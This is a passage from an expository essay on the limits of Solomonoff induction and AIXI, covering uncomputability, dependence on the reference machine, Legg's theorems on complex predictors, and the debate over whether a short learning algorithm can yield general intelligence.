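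Some versions of the theory divide by M(x) instead, so the two probabilities may add up to less than 1. Sterkenburg proves separately that no program can approach these predictions from below. If one could, a second program could use it to write ones until it confirmed that the predictor gives a further 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because any sequence that continues with ones forever is computable. The second program would then write a 0 and start again with ones. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give a probability below 1/2 to each of its infinitely many zeros.

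The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. Extending the class to all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's construction still works if it can use an oracle for the halting problem. Sterkenburg points out that the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability. Leike and Hutter prove that if the stalling programs are removed, the mixture is not even limit-computable for some reference machines.

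### When to stop computing

Anyone who wants to use M has to stop the approximation and make a prediction. They could run every program of up to 40 bits for a million steps, or wait until the estimate has changed by less than 1% over the last billion steps. If a program can carry out the stopping rule, the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Otherwise, we still have no computable way to make the predictions. This argument by Sterkenburg seems decisive against the idea that limit-computability makes a universal method nearly achievable.

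Defenders can still claim that M is a standard, even if it is not a method. Leike and Hutter require any such ideal to be at least limit-computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it. M meets this requirement. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that by default it is not. A version of AIXI that accepts actions within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

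Ebtekar and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as a formal optimum in the limit of infinite computation, which is compatible with everything Putnam proved. But Sterkenburg asks why we should want Levin's semimeasures at all if an ideal need not be computable. A mixture of all well-behaved computable sources also learns every computable pattern, and its probabilities add up to 1.

### The choice of reference machine

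The constant cost of switching reference machines matters less as data accumulate. A constant of 100 bits shows why.

Suppose a reference machine requires 100 extra bits at the start of every program. It runs the rest of the program normally, but flips each of the first 100 output bits if the corresponding extra bit is a 1. When coin flips determine the program, the extra bits are random too, and so are the first 100 outputs. A universal predictor based on this machine therefore gives each of the first 100 bits a probability of 1/2, whatever the data. It starts learning at bit 101, and the first 100 bits have no effect on its later predictions.

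Over a million bits, the scrambling adds at most about 100 bits of loss, or 0.0001 bits per prediction. But if the data set has only 100 bits, the predictor learns nothing from it. The designer could also have required a million extra bits. So for any fixed data set, there is no limit to how much the choice of machine can matter. Sterkenburg emphasises that this is true even though the average effect vanishes for any two machines fixed in advance.

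The choice of machine can also lead two predictors to disagree confidently. Suppose two machines can each imitate the other with a 100-bit interpreter, and two rules, R and S, fit the 50 bits seen so far but disagree about the next one. On the first machine R takes 30 bits and S takes 80. On the second the lengths are reversed. If we ignore all other programs, the first machine's predictor gives odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, about a quadrillion to one, in favour of R, and the second's gives the same odds in favour of S. The next bit will eliminate one of the rules and give one of the predictors about 50 bits of loss. That loss is well within the guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't help someone who needed to know that particular bit.

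If the data come from a computable source, predictors based on different machines almost certainly converge on the same probabilities. Sterkenburg credits the philosopher Sven Neth with noticing that appealing to this convergence conflicts with the usual answer to uncomputability, which is that we can use computable approximations. Approximations based on different machines need not converge on the same predictions.

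A natural choice of universal machine would remove the difficulty. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists. Requiring a short interpreter on some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine.

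The oracle version of the theory is a partial answer because it bases the choice of language on what the learner has, which is less arbitrary than choosing a machine by taste. But the scrambling machine would still scramble its first 100 outputs even if its oracle contained every library in the world. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a reference machine that keeps all the constants in their theorems small, but they acknowledge that a universal prior can distribute probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length.

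### How a bad machine ruins AIXI

For an agent, the loss from a bad machine has no such limit. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as always pulling the left lever. They add a special environment to AIXI's mixture that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. If this environment has 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 1%, every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the prior is still universal.

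Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1. If AIXI departs from the policy, its expected reward is 0 in the special environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so at most 0.01 overall. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so exceeds 0.01. While it follows the policy, the special environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so their weights never change and experience cannot correct the prior.

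In the earlier problem with two levers, this AIXI would pull the left lever forever and never learn that the right one gives twice the reward. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. The exception is an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, which predicts well because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

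The bad machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the good one. In pure prediction, those extra bits add at most about seven bits to the total loss. Agents differ from predictors because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

These results also undermine Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which weights environments by their complexity on the reference machine. Depending on the machine, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

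Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it does take. More exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine, but it sometimes has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. These replies show that a different agent can have better guarantees, but they don't restore the claim that AIXI is optimal on every reference machine.

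### Errors on the bits that matter

Even in pure prediction, a small total loss doesn't guarantee good predictions where we need them. In a sequence where every bit appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11, the first bit of each pair may be anything, but the second is always predictable. Because the rule is so simple, one would expect Solomonoff induction to make a small total error on the second bits.

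The usual bound on Solomonoff induction limits only its total loss, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions on the predictable bits of a sequence. Suppose a sequence consists of 1,000 pairs of bits, and the second bit of each pair copies the first. A short program that treats each first bit as a coin flip and then predicts the copy with certainty loses 1,000 bits, all of them on the first bits. Solomonoff induction therefore loses at most 1,000 bits plus the length of that program. But if a regularity in the first bits lets it lose only 900 bits on them, the bound allows it to lose 100 bits plus the program's length on the copies.

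In October 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that this gap exists. For some computable patterns, the summed error on the predictable bits exceeds any fixed bound. An earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane implied that the individual errors tend to zero, but its proof relied on a private communication that Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find publicly available. They give a bound on the sum of squared errors, which implies the same convergence.

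Their proof uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who take turns distributing probability over the branches of a tree. Alice tries to put a lot of probability on continuations that break the pattern, relative to what Bob has put at the same place. If Bob has a computable strategy that limits her success, his distribution is one of the semimeasures in M's mixture. M dominates that distribution, so M's errors are limited too.

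The bound on the summed squared error depends on the factor by which M dominates Bob's distribution. For a pattern with a k-bit program, the bound grows like k⁴ × 4ᵏ. With k = 20, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times an unknown constant. The corresponding bound for a whole random source with a 20-bit program is about 7, plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether general patterns allow a polynomial bound like the one they proved for labels.

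The failure is less severe in practice than it sounds, because the lower bound on the summed error grows slowly, like log N / (log log N)², where N is the number of bits. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also mention a variant, online algorithmic probability, that keeps the summed error on labels below a constant. Defenders can still say that universal prediction learns simple patterns in complicated data, but they can no longer assume that the standard version does so with a small total error.

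### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg disputes the common view that Solomonoff induction justifies Ockham's razor. He argues that the theory's guarantees come from dominance, the inequality from which the regret bound follows. Dominance requires every hypothesis to have a positive weight, but it doesn't require simpler hypotheses to have more weight.

The mixture of three hypotheses from the beginning illustrates this. Originally the fair coin had weight 1/4 and the longer alternating program had 1/16. If we swap these weights, the alternating rule has a posterior probability of 98% after 0101, instead of 80%. If the data came from a coin, the posterior would still come to favor the coin, just a little later. The mixture's regret is now at most 4 bits against the coin and 2 bits against the alternating rule, whereas the original weights gave bounds of 2 and 4 bits.

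Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that describes the same class of universal predictors in several ways. We can obtain these predictors by feeding universal machines coin flips or suitable input from other computable sources, or by mixing Levin's semimeasures with any computable positive weights. Only the coin-flip description directly links a high probability to a short program. Because all the descriptions give the same predictors, the predictors' success can't be evidence for that particular description.

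Defenders can reply that a preference for simplicity is hard to avoid when there are infinitely many hypotheses. The weights must add up to at most 1, so only finitely many hypotheses, and therefore only finitely many long programs, can have a weight above one in a million or any other positive threshold. Hutter also showed that weights based on program length are nearly as good as any others with a short description, which is a further reason to use them as a default. But both arguments leave a designer free to favour any finite set of complicated hypotheses, and which descriptions count as short still depends on the chosen machine. The sceptics have largely won on this point, since Ebtekar and colleagues no longer claim that simple explanations are more likely to be true.

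### The theory as a guide for machine learning

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg doubts that it can, either as a description of machine learning or as advice to people who work on it.

Every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. For example, we can design a universal machine on which the only working program of up to 40 bits is Laplace's rule. If we approximate M on this machine by running only programs of up to 40 bits, we get Laplace's rule exactly. People could therefore have described machine learning as getting closer to Solomonoff induction whatever researchers had built.

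The advice to "approximate Solomonoff induction" doesn't specify which of infinitely many universal predictors to approximate, or which feasible approximations are better than others. Any approximation that we can run also loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, which was the reason for choosing this ideal. Sterkenburg thinks little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather have researchers identify their method's inductive bias and work out which data it suits.

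Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues as an example. They set the parameters of a neural network at random and recorded which function on bit strings it computed. The probability of each function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard compression algorithm. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but he sees it as evidence of a particular bias that matches a particular compressor. It remains to be explained why that bias suits real data and when it doesn't.

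Ebtekar and colleagues can answer the charge that the description is empty. If we choose the reference machine before looking at the predictor, Laplace's rule no longer counts as a good approximation, because it fails on 010101…, which an ordinary machine can produce with a short program. Experiments can then settle whether a neural network predicts the outputs of short programs in a given language. The objection to the advice is harder to answer, because their regret bound ignores computing time and so doesn't help an engineer choose between two learners that can both run in the time available.

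## The dispute over whether a short learning algorithm is enough

In this dispute, a learner is general if it can learn what our world contains, such as languages, faces, the way objects move, and the skills of trades and sciences. That is enough for an engineer choosing between two learners, even if neither can learn every computable pattern. Nobody has exactly defined the class of patterns our world contains, but it seems far smaller than the class of all computable sequences, so Putnam's argument doesn't rule out a computable learner for it.

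All sides agree that a competent adult or AI system has an enormous amount of detailed knowledge and skill, but they disagree about how much has to be in place before learning starts. One view is that a short algorithm can learn all of it from data, given enough computing time. The other is that evolution, culture or engineers have to supply a large part of it piece by piece.

### The record of built-in knowledge

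The best-known case for short algorithms is historical. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that exploit growing computing power. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with practice against themselves. In the 1970s, speech-recognition systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Early computer-vision systems searched for edges and cylinders, whereas modern neural networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image, and a few similar assumptions.

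Sutton argues that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, that building in researchers' knowledge helps at first but the resulting systems then stop improving, and that search and learning keep improving as long as computing power grows. He concludes that researchers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" and leave the discoveries to the system.

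The argument generalises from a handful of fields and doesn't appeal to Solomonoff induction or Turing machines. It is strong evidence that other methods eventually outperform those that rely on hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence that a short algorithm can learn everything else. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs, but it can't practise running a hospital that way.

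A method can improve with more computation and still be hopelessly inefficient. An exhaustive search through programs, for example, reaches programs only one bit longer each time computing power doubles. Sutton says that if computing power stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. His lesson therefore supports general, simple methods, but it doesn't show that they are efficient.

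### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) rests mainly on the human brain. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with one brain design, although none of these has much to do with tasks on the African savannah. That design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with 100 million repeating units that start from random connections. Since some algorithm can do whatever a brain does, he concludes that a fairly short algorithm can learn all the things people have learned.

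The step from brains to algorithms requires only the physical Church–Turing thesis, which few people in this debate would reject. The argument also has an advantage over any appeal to Solomonoff induction, because a brain finishes its computations in time to act on them.

Byrnes uses industrial design to illustrate the kind of generality he means. He thinks no research and development will be needed to adapt AI to such a field, whereas economists expect people to have to do that work and many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do it. He compares this with human brains, of which there are 8 billion copies of roughly one design. If one of them wants to do industrial design, "it can just figure it out".

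However, no single brain invented rockets. It took people thousands of years of accumulating tools, writing and teaching. Byrnes can reply that brains of the same design produced all of that culture, starting with none, which is a good answer to the claim that a learner needs content from outside. But then the achievement required the time and data of billions of lives, so the existence proof is much weaker evidence of efficiency.

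The genome premise limits the length of the design, but a learner that fits in a genome could still be full of specialised parts. Byrnes argues that brains do more than imitate, because children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. Someone who believes in innate structure could use the same children as evidence of a bias specific to language.

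Byrnes also predicts that this kind of AI will need very little computing power, perhaps one consumer graphics card, and at most about 30 person-years of work to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing humans. This prediction doesn't follow from the algorithm being short. A commenter on his post points out that a 30-page guide could convey much of the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research. To the commenter, the brain looks considerably more complex than those models.

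Byrnes argues that a short learning algorithm could exist even though no one has found it yet, since other simple ideas took a long time to find. Wheeled suitcases arrived late, and causal inference confused people for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples support him, but they also show that a short idea can be hard to find. If that is true of learning algorithms, it may also be true of the patterns they have to find.

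### Turing machines and blind spots

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

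LeCun thinks that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He says people are terrible at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he said that a general architecture can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and the large models behind current AI are approximate Turing machines. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

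Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is not a valid argument about learning. A universal machine can run any program it is given, whereas a learner has to find the program from data. A laptop is as close to a universal machine as a brain is, yet it learns nothing until someone installs a learning algorithm. Taken literally, the claim is also false, because Putnam's proof applies even to learners with unlimited time and memory. Universality shows that a system can represent anything computable, but this is as true of a laptop with no software as it is of the brain or Solomonoff induction.

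His remark about chess is better evidence, because inventing a game, or a Boeing 747, is something that people did in finite time.

LeCun's side replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper he co-wrote. The paper argues that even if brains are approximately universal, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. It adds that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

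The fraction is indeed tiny. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) functions that assign a yes or no to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs. Fewer than one in 16 million of these functions has a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the others are close to patternless tables, which a learner could master only by seeing almost every entry. So the counting argument shows that people are not universal learners, which Hassabis had already conceded, but not how many of our world's patterns they can learn.

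Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorems. They add that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. The energy argument assumes that a generalist has to prepare for every task in advance, but a learner can instead spend its energy on tasks as it meets them.

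The no-free-lunch theorems don't favour specialists once we drop the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Suppose we have 1,000 specialised predictors, each the best in its field. A mixture that gives them equal weight loses at most about ten bits in total relative to whichever specialist suits the data, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The reasoning behind Solomonoff induction is valid and useful here, because it shows that a predictor can cover many fields with very little extra data. But the mixture may need far more computation, because it has to run all 1,000 specialists at first unless it can identify the right one with little computation.

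The paper's arguments about computation are stronger. It points out that planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect generality across arbitrary environments to require little computation. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at each of them if the tasks compete for the same parameters. Some large models avoid this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. The paper's main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The paper predicts that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well, unless it developed a specialised part for folding proteins.

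Still, the two men are closer than the exchange suggests. Instead of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Their definition is at least as broad as what most people mean by general intelligence. They accept Sutton's lesson, and distinguish knowledge of a domain from concentration on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. Years earlier, in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, LeCun described deep learning as assembling many modules with "a single principle to train everything".

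LeCun doesn't oppose short learning rules, but he and his co-authors reject the idea that one architecture will be enough, because they think fast adaptation needs a hierarchy of different models. Hassabis did not claim that existing systems had achieved human-level generality, and in January 2026 he described them as "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Many tools

The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with the simple-core view more directly. He has long criticised the scenario in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly overtakes the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes his description of it in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson summarises the reasoning behind the scenario in conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016). According to that reasoning, human-level intelligence relies on a small number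 of algorithms or large-scale features of the brain, so a single insight could improve AI a great deal, and a few might be enough to match or surpass people in many domains.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that intelligence depends mainly on a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. Specific tools account for most of the value in other technologies, and he sees no reason why innovations in intelligence should differ. He expects intelligence to resemble organisms and industries, which progress through many small improvements, more than the simple essences to which academic fields often reduce their subjects. He concludes that AI will progress in the same way.

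Hanson's argument relies on a reference class, so it depends on what we compare. Industry does consist of many specific tools, but people who share one brain design invented them all. Hanson's description of the tools is therefore compatible with Byrnes's description of the brain. Hanson's conclusion also requires the brain itself to be a collection of specific tools.

Hanson's evidence for this is research on what makes humans unique, which he reads as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear change in architecture. Byrnes relies on almost the same fact, that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, to argue that the core must be simple. On its own, this fact fits both explanations, because a few small changes could have made accumulated culture possible, as Hanson thinks, or scaled up a powerful learning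 algorithm that was already there.

One part of the older debate, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument over Cyc, has a result. Cyc's staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and Yudkowsky said that the system knew nothing about the real world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, judges that he was right, since modern language models are far more capable and don't need anything from Cyc. It adds that Hanson had conceded at least part of the point by 2011. But the models that made Cyc obsolete learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so content mattered as much as Hanson expected, although people wrote hardly any of it to train them.

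The psychologist Steven Pinker defended a more sweeping version of the many-tools view in a debate about AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker argues that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", so there will be no wonder algorithm, "just better and better gadgets". Solomonoff induction is a counterexample to this claim in principle, because the same short rule can learn to predict weather or chess games well, depending on the data. It is still possible that every learning algorithm efficient enough to use in practice is specialized.

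### Innate structure

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a similar dispute in neuroscience. One camp regards the brain as a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, in which learning mostly adjusts existing algorithms. The other, which goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform structure, holds that a single learning algorithm accounts for most of the brain's abilities.

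In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe much of their ability to innate wiring, and less to clever learning during their lives. Because a genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, he inferred that it must encode compact rules for growing the wiring. If he is right, innate structure can have a short description, but evolution had to search for those rules over hundreds of millions of years.

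Learning speed is a common argument for innate structure. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions, and suggests that evolution optimised people to learn from few examples. But the teenager has already spent more than 15 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The 100 hours count only the time taken to add driving to those skills, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the teenager's advantage was present at birth.

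In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that makes explicit the distinction the driving comparison blurs. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, intelligence is a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising. On this definition, a driving program full of hand-written rules gets little credit for driving well, and neither does one that needed millions of hours of practice. Chollet calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. His definition leaves open whether an efficient learner has to be long or short.

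### Doubts about a simple theory

Some sceptics doubt that intelligence has a simple theory, whatever the length of the algorithm. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for the outlook he was questioning. *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his description of it as a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Biologists can't write an exact equation for an organism's evolutionary fitness, as physicists can for momentum, because fitness depends on the whole body, all the genes and the environment.

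Ngo compares intelligence to fitness mainly because every example of intelligence we have is messy, including animals, people and neural networks. He grants that people do well in domains they did not evolve for. But an animal can also be fit in a new environment, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to put into an equation. He doesn't accept AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason he wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

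The comparison with physics seems right, and it resembles Ashley's objection in Yudkowsky's dialogue that the good reasoning may all be inside the programs. The comparison with fitness is less damaging to the simple-core view than it first appears. There may be no simple formula for fitness, but natural selection can be described in one sentence: organisms copy themselves with variations, and the variants that reproduce more become common. That simple process created every fit organism, and a short algorithm could likewise produce competence that has no simple theory. Sutton holds both views, since he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex and concludes that we should not try to design them. However, natural selection was extremely slow, so it is a simple and general process but not an efficient one.

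### Where the two views part

Part of the dispute may be over what counts as a simple learning algorithm. Solomonoff induction can be defined in two lines, while a design that fits in a genome could be millions of times longer and still be small compared with everything a person learns. Byrnes would call that design simple, and Hanson might call it a large set of tools. Until both sides state a length in bits, and say whether it includes the products of evolution and culture, they can seem to disagree even when they agree on every fact.

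A second question is whether a short learner could find complex skills in a feasible number of tries. If a skill requires a 300-bit program, no computer could try every candidate of that length. But if the program consists of ten 30-bit parts, and the learner can tell when it has found each one, it needs at most about 11 billion tries. A short learner could build its own library this way without help from engineers. Believers in a simple core have to assume that most of the skills worth having can be learned through such intermediate steps. If many can't, the learner has to get the missing parts from somewhere else.

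This raises the question of whether our world's patterns are hard to find. Discussing what a classical computer can model, Hassabis observes that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026). Structures that arose gradually may well have the intermediate steps that a search needs. But an encrypted message is also highly structured, and its structure is useless to someone without the key. Goldfeder and colleagues are more pessimistic about raw sensory data. They consider the physical world too rich and random to learn by predicting pixels, and want systems to predict compact summaries instead. Someone or something must then discover which summaries to use.

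The two sides draw different lessons from existing learners. Language models have a short training procedure, as Sutton's view suggests, but they also depend on a vast store of human text, which fits Hanson's view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things, although both models use the same simple architecture. Byrnes explains the progress of such models much as Hanson does, attributing it to huge amounts of computing power and laborious research. But he regards that labour as a workaround for the lack of a better algorithm, and his main evidence that a better one exists is the brain.

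## Why a very powerful predictor must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no computable predictor with a short description can come close to the generality of Solomonoff induction. People who doubt that intelligence has a simple core sometimes cite this theorem. The proof is sound, but the theorem rules out much less than it seems to.

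### Learning every sequence up to n bits

Legg's assumptions favor the predictor. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess, 0 or 1, for the next one. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. That point may come arbitrarily late, and nobody needs to be able to tell when it has passed.

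The set Cₙ consists of all computable sequences whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most n bits. In this setting, a predictor is general if it learns every sequence in Cₙ for a large n.

Some very short predictors learn sequences far more complex than themselves. One of Legg's examples is a long random string followed by zeros forever. If the string has a million bits, the shortest program for the sequence is also about a million bits long, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it after about half a million wrong guesses. A short program can also learn a sequence that repeats a random million-bit block forever. It checks whether the data have started to repeat and, if so, continues the repetition by copying the block from the earlier data.

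Legg's theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ, so it does not support the claim that a learner can predict only sequences no more complex than itself.

### Turning a predictor against itself

The proof bounds the number of bits needed to describe the sequence in Putnam's diagonal argument, where each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's program and fixed instructions for running it and flipping each guess. Suppose the instructions take 200 bits. Then every 1,000-bit predictor guesses every bit wrong on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,200 bits, so it cannot learn all of C₁₂₀₀. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence in Cₙ must be at least about n − 200 bits long. The actual length of the instructions depends on the reference machine but not on n or the predictor.

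As with Putnam's argument, random guesses don't help. Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring a reward.

### What the extra bits contain

Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor for Cₙ that is only slightly longer than n bits. Of the programs up to n bits long, some number h print forever, and the predictor includes h in its code. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds the first of these whose output matches the k bits seen so far, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs print k + 1 bits, and the predictor settles on one that generates the sequence. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits.

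The predictor needs h to determine how long to wait. If the stored number were too high, it would wait forever for a program that had stalled. If the number were too low, it might stop before a slow program with the right answer had printed its next bit. So in this construction the extra thousand bits are information about which programs stall, not about languages, faces or any other pattern in the data. The predictor can't learn this information from the sequence.

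Legg also proves that some individual sequences are this demanding. He combines all valid predictors shorter than n bits into one that follows whichever of them has made the fewest errors so far, then builds a sequence by inverting the combined predictor's guesses. At every step, one of the predictors with the fewest errors makes another, so every predictor in the combination makes infinitely many errors. No predictor shorter than n bits therefore learns the sequence, although the sequence's complexity is only slightly more than n.

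### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg finds that some claims that a particular program learns all of Cₙ are true but unprovable in this way.

Suppose a program searches through every proof that follows from some set of axioms. When it finds a proof that a particular predictor learns all of Cₙ, it prints that predictor and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, some fixed code and the number n. If n is a million, we can write it in about 30 bits. If everything else takes 5,000 bits, the program is about 5,030 bits long, so any predictor it prints has a complexity of at most about 5,030 bits. But any predictor that learns all of Cₙ for this n must have a complexity of nearly a million bits. So if the axioms prove only true statements, the search never finds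 such a proof.

Legg estimates that, for reasonable axioms and reference machines, we can no longer prove that a particular program learns all of Cₙ once n passes about 1,000. Such programs still exist for larger n. Writing every possible value of h into his construction would give a list of 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs, at least one of which learns all of Cₙ, but we could not prove which one. He concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

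*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares these theorems with the guarantees for learners that weigh hypotheses as Solomonoff induction does. Those guarantees hold only if the true source is among the hypotheses, which is a good reason to include as many hypotheses as possible. But the paper concludes from the negative results that there is "no hope" for an implementable general learning algorithm that can learn any computable data. That conclusion is correct, but whether it matters in practice depends on which computable data a learner will meet.

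### Only slow sequences cause trouble

Computing an inverted sequence takes about as long as running the predictor it defeats. If the predictor needs a year for each guess, this method produces one bit of the sequence a year.

Legg uses the same observation to prove a positive result. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After n bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then takes its prediction from the first program that agrees with the data and has printed the next bit. Eventually the programs it tries include the right one, and every program ahead of that one has either conflicted with the data or run out of time. Like h, the time limit determines when to stop waiting. The predictor therefore has a fixed length, even though the sequences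 it learns can have arbitrarily high complexity.

The limit of 2ⁿ steps is extremely lenient. By the 119th bit, it allows more steps than a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second could have taken since the Big Bang. Legg notes that a faster-growing limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would work too.

This doesn't contradict his main theorem. The short predictor also has an inverted sequence that it never learns, but that sequence takes more than 2ⁿ steps to compute, so it falls outside the class. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes this as an arms race over computing resources. For any time limit of this kind, some predictor can learn every sequence computed within the limit, and some evader, a program that tries to produce unpredictable bits, can learn to evade every predictor that runs within it.

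Legg's short predictor may need a very large amount of data, because it follows one program at a time and may have to eliminate nearly all the shorter programs before it reaches the right one. For a source with a 30-bit program, Legg and colleagues give a bound of about 21 on the total error of a weighted mixture. Their bound for a learner that always follows the single most probable hypothesis is about 23 billion, although they note that its actual error is often much smaller.

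A weighted vote solves the data problem here too. We can weight the programs by length, as in Solomonoff induction, and treat any program that exceeds the time limit as giving each bit a probability of 1/2. By the usual regret argument, if a program of 1,000 bits meets the limit from the thousandth bit onwards, the vote makes at most about 2,000 wrong guesses on its output. This predictor is short, needs little data and learns everything in the time-limited class, but it is far too slow to be practical.

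Legg says that limiting the time for generating a sequence, without limiting the predictor, makes learning in the limit "trivial". He suggests limiting both and studying how quickly the predictor learns, but warns that this analysis would be much harder.

### Axioms in place of a time limit

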